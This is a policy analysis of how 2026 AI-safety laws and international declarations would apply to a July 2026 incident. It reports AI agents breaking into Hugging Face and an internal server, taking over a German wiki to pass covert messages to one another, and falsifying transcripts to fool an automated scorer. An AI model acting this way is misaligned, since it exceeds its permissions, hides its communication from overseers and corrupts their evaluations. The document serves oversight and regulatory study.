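Most of the companies that signed the White House Accord already have binding duties in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will add more in January 2027. Unlike the accord, these laws let a government fine a company that hides an accident or breaks its own safety rules. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, and the European rules may not have covered the main model involved.

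### California's SB 53

The three state laws share a template, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, protects its models' parameters from theft, uses outside assessors and handles the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them, although it does not have to involve any. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency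 Services regular confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but the company writes them and can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). Violations of a vague framework are harder to prove, so the law gives developers some reason to write vaguely.

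Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gets at a model's parameters without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

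A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but its penalties apply only to large ones, so a developer with revenue of $400 million could conceal an incident without risking a fine under the law.

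### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) gave the state's RAISE Act its present form. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's thresholds, framework and definition of an incident, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. That period begins when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, and the office can make further rules, including on what a company must disclose after an incident.

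The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, became law on July 6, 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. It also has a 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is a mandatory annual outside audit of large developers, which settles some questions the White House Accord leaves open. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but can require the auditor to read it on site and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

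The audit checks whether a developer complied with the law's requirements, chiefly by following its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework would prevent a disaster. The state is entitled to see only the redacted report, and developers may redact trade secrets. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence in October for roughly that reason.

Summaries of SB 315 give different start dates for incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028, while a summary from the technology vendor Carahsoft gives January 2027. Carahsoft's date fits the statute better, because the 2028 date appears in the provisions on frameworks and audits but not in the section on incidents, and Illinois bills that pass before June normally take effect the following January.

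### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

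Since August 2025, these companies have had to assess and reduce the risks from their models. Article 55 also requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code allows ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories give the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model, but publish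 much less.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A developer can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched properly and found nobody qualified. The requirement complements the Illinois audit, which examines the company's compliance but does not require model testing.

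Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Act still binds Meta, which has to show that it complies in another way. But the Act sets no deadline in days, so Meta could have more room to argue about what "undue delay" means.

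| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | As California |
| Public documents | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | Framework; report with each new model | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report |
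| Reportable incident | Serious harm to people, rights, property, environment or infrastructure; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | As California | As California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk |
| Outside assessors | Code requires outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Developer must disclose their role | As California | Compulsory annual audit |
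| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Incident reports January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion (an invented figure), the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and about $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost it far more than the fine. The American states rely much more on publicity than the EU does.

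### EU enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It has been cautious about using these powers so far. Its AI Office had already been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the tool of first choice. The formal powers are for cases that dialogue does not resolve.

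The first known test came from an incident in the spring, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. The date would help show whether OpenAI had reported without undue delay. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything publicly. The Commission had announced no enforcement step at that point, and a spokesperson said it remained in close contact with the company.

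It is also unclear which deadline applied, because the agents stole nothing from the wiki and did no measurable harm, and the Code sets no obvious deadline for alarming model behavior that causes no damage.

In the spring, the Commission said its new powers would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos model "if needed", according to the privacy association IAPP. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, but the Commission has not said whether the threat of using those powers helped ENISA get access.

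One can reasonably argue for patience, since a developer may explain more in a conversation than in a legal dispute, and a fine based on a misunderstanding would damage a new regulator. But before August, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early, because developers will learn from the first few months how seriously to take the rules. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that this period was "likely to set the tone for years". The Commission also has to consider the US government's reaction. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

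### Applying the laws to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its models were responsible for the break-in. SB 53 and the European reporting duty were in force by then, although the European Commission could not yet impose fines. The New York and Illinois laws were not in force, so how they would apply to this incident is hypothetical.

Nobody died or was injured, and no known estimate puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves only the deception clause of the state laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, took it apart soon after the incident:

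- The agents had to deceive OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide anything.
- This had to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. It arguably did, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, and nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The agents' conduct had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest part to establish, since the actual harm was limited and a long way from mass injury or enormous losses.

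On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. On August 26, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. That finding makes the case for deception much stronger than it was in July. But the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer, and a court would have to decide whether a scorer is part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

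The question of catastrophic risk is also less clear-cut than the state's answer suggests. The statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. OpenAI could reply that breaking into one technology company falls far short of causing $1 billion of damage. Both arguments are reasonable, which is a problem when the law requires a company to decide within days.

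In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the model involved. Nearly all the agents ran on the unreleased research model. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that the reporting duty is tied to market access. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. The theft of credentials and private code looks like a cybersecurity breach under the Code, so OpenAI may have had to report Sol's part in it. OpenAI might argue that the version with reduced safeguards was not the product it sold. The Commission has confirmed OpenAI's report about the wiki, but no report about Hugging Face is publicly known.

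| Law | Did the intrusion qualify? | Deadline if the clock started on July 20 | Recipient | Whom the recipient could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Officials concluded that it did not; arguable | August 4 | Office of Emergency Services | State legislature, governor and agencies; federal government |
| New York (hypothetical) | Arguable, same definition | July 23 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | "Other governmental entities" |
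| Illinois (hypothetical) | Arguable, same definition | July 23 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | State legislature, governor and agencies; federal government |
| EU | Doubtful for the research model; arguable for GPT-5.6 Sol | July 25 under the Code | AI Office | Foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21, before any of these deadlines. A report would have been more useful earlier in the month. On July 5, OpenAI learned that agents had gained administrator rights on an internal server. A 72-hour deadline from that day would have expired on July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the attack ended. But the deception clause fits what OpenAI knew on July 5 even less well than it fits the attack. State officials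 would also have had no duty to warn other companies and no reason to single out Hugging Face.

A company can violate SB 53 even when it has no incident to report. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's first public statement left out the earlier warnings. The law allows a defence for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which OpenAI could raise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack, but it is not publicly known whether the investigation covers OpenAI's statement.

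### What regulators may tell one another

California's and Illinois's laws list their own legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government as recipients with whom officials may share an incident report. Neither list includes other states or foreign governments. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they share anything. If OpenAI had reported the intrusion to California, the state could have told the federal government, which could then have told the British government or the EU. New York's wording is broader and does not clearly exclude a foreign regulator.

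The rules for sharing summaries of risk from internal use are stricter. New York's office may pass these summaries to other government bodies, but the sharing clauses in California and Illinois do not mention them. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the summaries could contain the first signs of a danger to national security, which a state emergency agency can do little about on its own.

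Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. An agreement with Britain or a US agency would take time to negotiate, so governments would have to start before the next emergency. Even with an agreement, a US agency could share only what US laws allow.

Developers are more willing to report in detail if they trust the recipient to keep secrets. California, New York and Illinois therefore exempt incident reports from their open-records laws. The public will get annual summaries with the names removed, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may also reveal which company it describes. A better compromise would let regulators send one another a short notice with the date,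 the type of failure and the kind of system at risk, and let recipients request the remaining details only if they need them.

### Models, companies and expertise beyond the laws' reach

The state laws at least cover models that a company uses only internally, because their definition of a frontier model does not depend on release. But a developer must summarise only the assessments it has made, and the laws set no minimum standard for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that this rewards a company for assessing its internal models less rigorously. They propose requiring reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or safety failures, even if nobody was hurt, and giving regulators the power to ask follow-up questions. California currently requires a report to include little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

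The laws are even weaker against developers abroad. A Chinese company with revenue below $500 million would be exempt from most of the American duties, and one without assets or staff in the United States could ignore a judgment. The Commission can order an open-weight model off the European market, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Regulators are also short of experts. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The chair of the California State Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

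The state laws also may not last. A White House order seeks to weaken state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, as IAPP reported when New York enacted its law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a court could strike one down and Congress could override it. The states have planned for federal rules differently. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, while New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it included equivalent audits. These provisions would not help if Congress prohibited state rules without replacing them.

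### Overlapping duties and the value of one strict law

Critics warn that the state laws could slow innovation and fracture national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. From January 2027, a developer with an incident that qualified under all the laws would have to notify five authorities: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and the AI Office. The deadlines would range from 72 hours to 15 days and might be counted from different moments. Some of the people best placed to write the reports would also be trying to stop the incident. Each extra report also creates another chance for a leak or for an inconsistency that a lawyer could use later.

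This is a good argument for a common form and a single place to file it, but a weak one for reducing the duties. The three states already use the same definition and require only a few sentences at first. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this shared model as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Audits and outside evaluations cost much more than notices, and duplicating them would waste the time of scarce testers. A single audit could cover both Illinois's requirements and the Code's if both governments accepted the result.

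One strict jurisdiction can also raise standards elsewhere, because developers are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each market. If an Illinois audit leads a company to fix its monitoring of internal agents, people in Kenya benefit too, and they can read the redacted report. Ideas also spread between legislatures. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits. Two years later Illinois passed a law requiring such audits. SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, believes his bill would have covered the July incident. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed that bill, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

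Copying can also weaken a law. New York's legislature first passed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state then cut these to $1 million and $3 million as it brought the act closer to California's. A strict jurisdiction also needs a market that developers do not want to lose. The EU probably has one, although a company could still release its best models there later than elsewhere.

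## The declarations of autumn 2026 and the United Nations

Few countries have a law like California's or the EU's, and fewer host a frontier developer. The rest rely mostly on persuasion. On September 21, 2026, leaders from 20 countries called for mandatory testing, and two days later the heads of three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. On November 9, France brought governments and companies together to back a list of joint promises. Nobody can enforce these promises, but companies made similar ones in Seoul in 2024, and lawmakers have since written the main one into law.

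### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised the first declaration. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. By the next day, when the Dutch government published the text, the number of countries had reached 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

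The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

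The text calls for "mandatory" testing in its request to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and these leaders did not promise to do so at home. They also did not specify how much access is enough or what a developer should do if its model fails.

The United States and China, which train most frontier models, did not sign, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council supported the call at its launch. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said the call had no real power, according to Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but wanted practical solutions to follow.

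### What the Security Council heard

France had stayed off the September list, as Le Monde Informatique noted in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but it held the Security Council's presidency that month and convened a meeting on AI on September 23, 2026. Britain had called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

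On the same day, Australia's prime minister, who had signed the September call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Four people from outside government briefed the Council: the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Most of the requests in this table come from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio's call for licensing comes from Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

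| Speaker | On incidents | On tests and technical standards | On limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared way to report them | Agreements that promote AI which is safe by design | Licences for frontier AI |
| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting, and secure channels for sharing threats | Common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks | Companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe |
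| Amodei | Notice of incidents that matter to global security | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to verify commitments | Narrow bans that every country can support, such as on using AI to make biological weapons |
| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of agents' full logs | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosure | None; wants more open-source AI, to spread control |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents. Governments could agree to this more easily than to anything else in the table, since it requires little more than a shared definition and someone to notify. Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, went furthest by calling for full logs. These would let outsiders check a developer's account of an accident, although some logs would have to go only to trusted recipients.

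The speakers disagreed more about limits. Altman did not say who would judge the evidence under his rule. If the company does, the rule changes little, whereas a licence would give that decision to a public authority. Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Any one company can slow down, as Anthropic's delay in November showed, but it still risks falling behind a rival.

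### American, Russian and Chinese positions

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department had made the economic version of this argument, saying that governments should see AI as an opportunity before seeing it as something to restrict, and should work through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

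The American objection has some merit. A UN body would give a say to governments that would like American companies to slow down, and it might take years to write rules for models that are out of date in months. But most of what the speakers asked for does not need a world authority. Countries can agree on what counts as an incident without giving anyone power over their companies, and the United States already works on shared test methods through the International Network.

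Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and said international dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Taken literally, this would exclude the companies that know the most about the models and let any government block a decision.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China as favouring shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. China gives up little by taking this position while the United States rejects any such framework. A proposal that required Chinese developers to do something specific, such as give foreign testers access to an unreleased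 model, would be a better test of China's position. China signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call.

### The promises of the Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace, with about 50 participants, many of them by video. Unlike the September call, the Paris Call has companies among its signatories and contains promises as well as requests. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

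| Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No date |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Comply strictly with rigorous safety standards | Those that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised |
| Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No detail on when or how much |
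| Developers support independent evaluation | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice |
| Developers can shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Share warnings of serious incidents | Signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

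The promise of strict compliance is only as demanding as the national standards it refers to. The United States has no federal safety standard for frontier models, so the promise adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI at home. The promise on independent evaluation is even weaker. Besides the qualifications in the table, the sentence contains a second "as appropriate", and a developer that has always given testers little access can say it is following existing practice.

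Some of this caution is reasonable. Synthesia, which makes AI-generated videos, signed the same text as OpenAI but does not need the same tests. A developer of open-weight models cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. The trouble is that each developer decides for itself what is appropriate. Developers are also asked to acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", editing a model to remove its refusals, but the text does not commit them to any particular remedy.

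The shutdown promise is the firmest one the developers made. It covers training and internal use, so it would have applied to the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, but the staff who handled the June 27 alert could already have stopped that test. The promise on warnings addresses the problem more directly because it mentions "precursor signals" of serious harm, and the June 27 alert was surely one. But the signatories agreed only that sharing such signals would be valuable.

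### Who signed in Paris

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, the same numbers as in early reports. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also endorsed the text, including Bengio's LawZero.

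The Dutch government's list, published on November 10, has nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments but not the missing company. Sakana AI may have withdrawn or been left off by mistake. The safest count is nine governments and at least nine companies.

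The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not contain the word. None of the three commits anyone to a method of verification, so the difference has had little practical effect so far.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on the Paris lists. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the September call are also on the Dutch declaration's list. Germany, Australia and Singapore are among the 15 that are not.

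### A shared account of the evidence

Governments are unlikely to agree on rules if they disagree about the facts, and three efforts are supposed to help them agree on the facts. The oldest is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023 and which Bengio chairs, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its full editions appear about once a year, which is slow for this subject. The 2026 edition came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

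The UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research without recommending policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel has been quicker than the report. It published a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, in time for the Assembly's annual debate. In that debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI.

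Neither group can demand anything from a developer. Their members could describe the July incident because OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had already published accounts of it. If OpenAI had kept the incident quiet, the panel would have had nothing to summarise. The two groups also share a leader in Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and whose own organisation endorsed the Paris Call. This probably helps keep their findings consistent, but it gives a government that dislikes the findings an excuse to call them political.

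The third effort is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where all UN members discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The EU's representative warned there that political debate about AI was moving faster than the evidence and that governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). The EU also stressed the importance of sharing information promptly across borders. On the second day, OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the delegates had no way of knowing about the warnings the company had already seen.

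The EU judged the Dialogue's success by whether it brought greater clarity and a willingness to keep working together. That is a modest standard, but perhaps the right one for a meeting of more than 190 governments. Smaller countries gain the most from the Dialogue. Kenya and Singapore have institutes that can test models, but most UN members have no such institute and, without the Dialogue, depend on what developers and larger governments tell them.

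### Britain's G20 plan and Guterres's deadline

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. After the Paris meeting, the British government still planned to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

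The G20's main advantage is that it includes all six of the large countries that did not sign the September call. That is also its main difficulty, because it works by consensus and the United States can block anything that looks like global governance. Britain would do best to start with the requests that the Council's speakers shared. A common definition of a serious incident and a list of officials to notify would fit into a summit communiqué, and neither would require a new institution.

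On November 23, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework needed "credible and independent oversight", and that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, whose makers earned public trust because governments held them to account.

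The history of aviation suggests that a year is very little time. States signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in December 1944, and it took effect more than two years later, even though aviation technology was not changing every few months. Guterres's term also ends on December 31, 2026, so holding governments to the deadline will fall to a successor, who can convene and embarrass them but cannot make them sign.

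### What happened to the Seoul promises

The record of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments gives some idea of what to expect from the Paris Call. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included American, European, South Korean, Emirati and Chinese developers. They promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. They also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

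The companies had promised a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could check whether they had published it. By the end of 2025, METR had counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies. Mistral AI was among those without one. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months, but took six months to produce it.

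Many of the published frameworks were also weak. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies could have reached 52% by adopting the best practices already in one another's frameworks. They generally did not put a number on the risk they would accept or name the capabilities that would make them stop development, though stopping was their most serious promise in Seoul. SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the commitments, so a low score does not prove a breach. SaferAI's head nevertheless endorsed the Paris Call, so the group evidently sees some value in such promises.

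In the best-known dispute, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking the commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The signatories had not appointed anyone to interpret the text and decide who was right.

Companies that fell short of their Seoul promises faced no penalty. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million while the company's final framework was two months overdue. Mistral AI signed the Paris Call despite its missing framework. Governments had asked for the promises but did not make their own contracts or invitations depend on whether companies kept them.

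### From declarations to law

The French AI safety group CeSIA says that the Paris Call lacks enforcement, and the Seoul record supports this criticism. The Paris Call is even harder to enforce through publicity than the Seoul commitments, because it has no deadline and no shared limit on risk. Under the Seoul commitments, a reporter could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework, but nobody can check whether a company has supported outside evaluation "where appropriate", as the Paris Call puts it.

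Defenders of declarations can reply that the main Seoul promise did not stay voluntary. Under the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, large developers now need a safety framework, and in California they can be fined for ignoring it. The Seoul promise probably made these requirements easier to introduce. When California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, most of the companies it would cover already had a framework, so they could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

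But the declaration does not deserve all the credit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, dates from February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The resulting laws do little about several of the companies that broke the promise. The three Chinese signatories, for example, had not published frameworks by METR's count, and they may be beyond California's reach.

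Legislatures are most likely to enact the parts of the Paris Call that they could copy with few changes. These include the shutdown mechanism for models in training, confidential channels for whistleblowers, and clear liability for cross-border harm. Each of the nine governments could legislate on any of these without the others' permission. A Canadian or Japanese statute could also bind Google and Meta, which made no commitments in Paris.

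## A verified agreement between the United States and China

A law in Canada or Japan can bind any company that sells AI there, but it cannot stop the United States or China from training a dangerous model. An agreement between those two governments might stop them, if each could check that the other was complying. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about accidents, but not to limit what they build. Researchers have designed agreements that would set limits. Inspectors could already check some of these limits, such as a cap on the number of chips in a known data centre. But nobody has a reliable way to find a small, secret data centre, and many of the ideas that improve AI need only a few chips to test.

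### Official contact so far

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can check whether the other is keeping that promise. By then, official talks on AI safety had stopped, and *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) puts the gap at two years. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

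China and the United States held the first session in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV reported that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session in New York. Days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed there to hold another round in November and establish the channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). On November 24, Caixin still described the next round as due that month, and it is unclear whether it took place.

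Before the New York session, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). In November he said the talks should protect both countries from the dangers of AI and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to Sputnik. Former American officials see insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities as another benefit (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The chance to gain that insight is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing good reason to say little.

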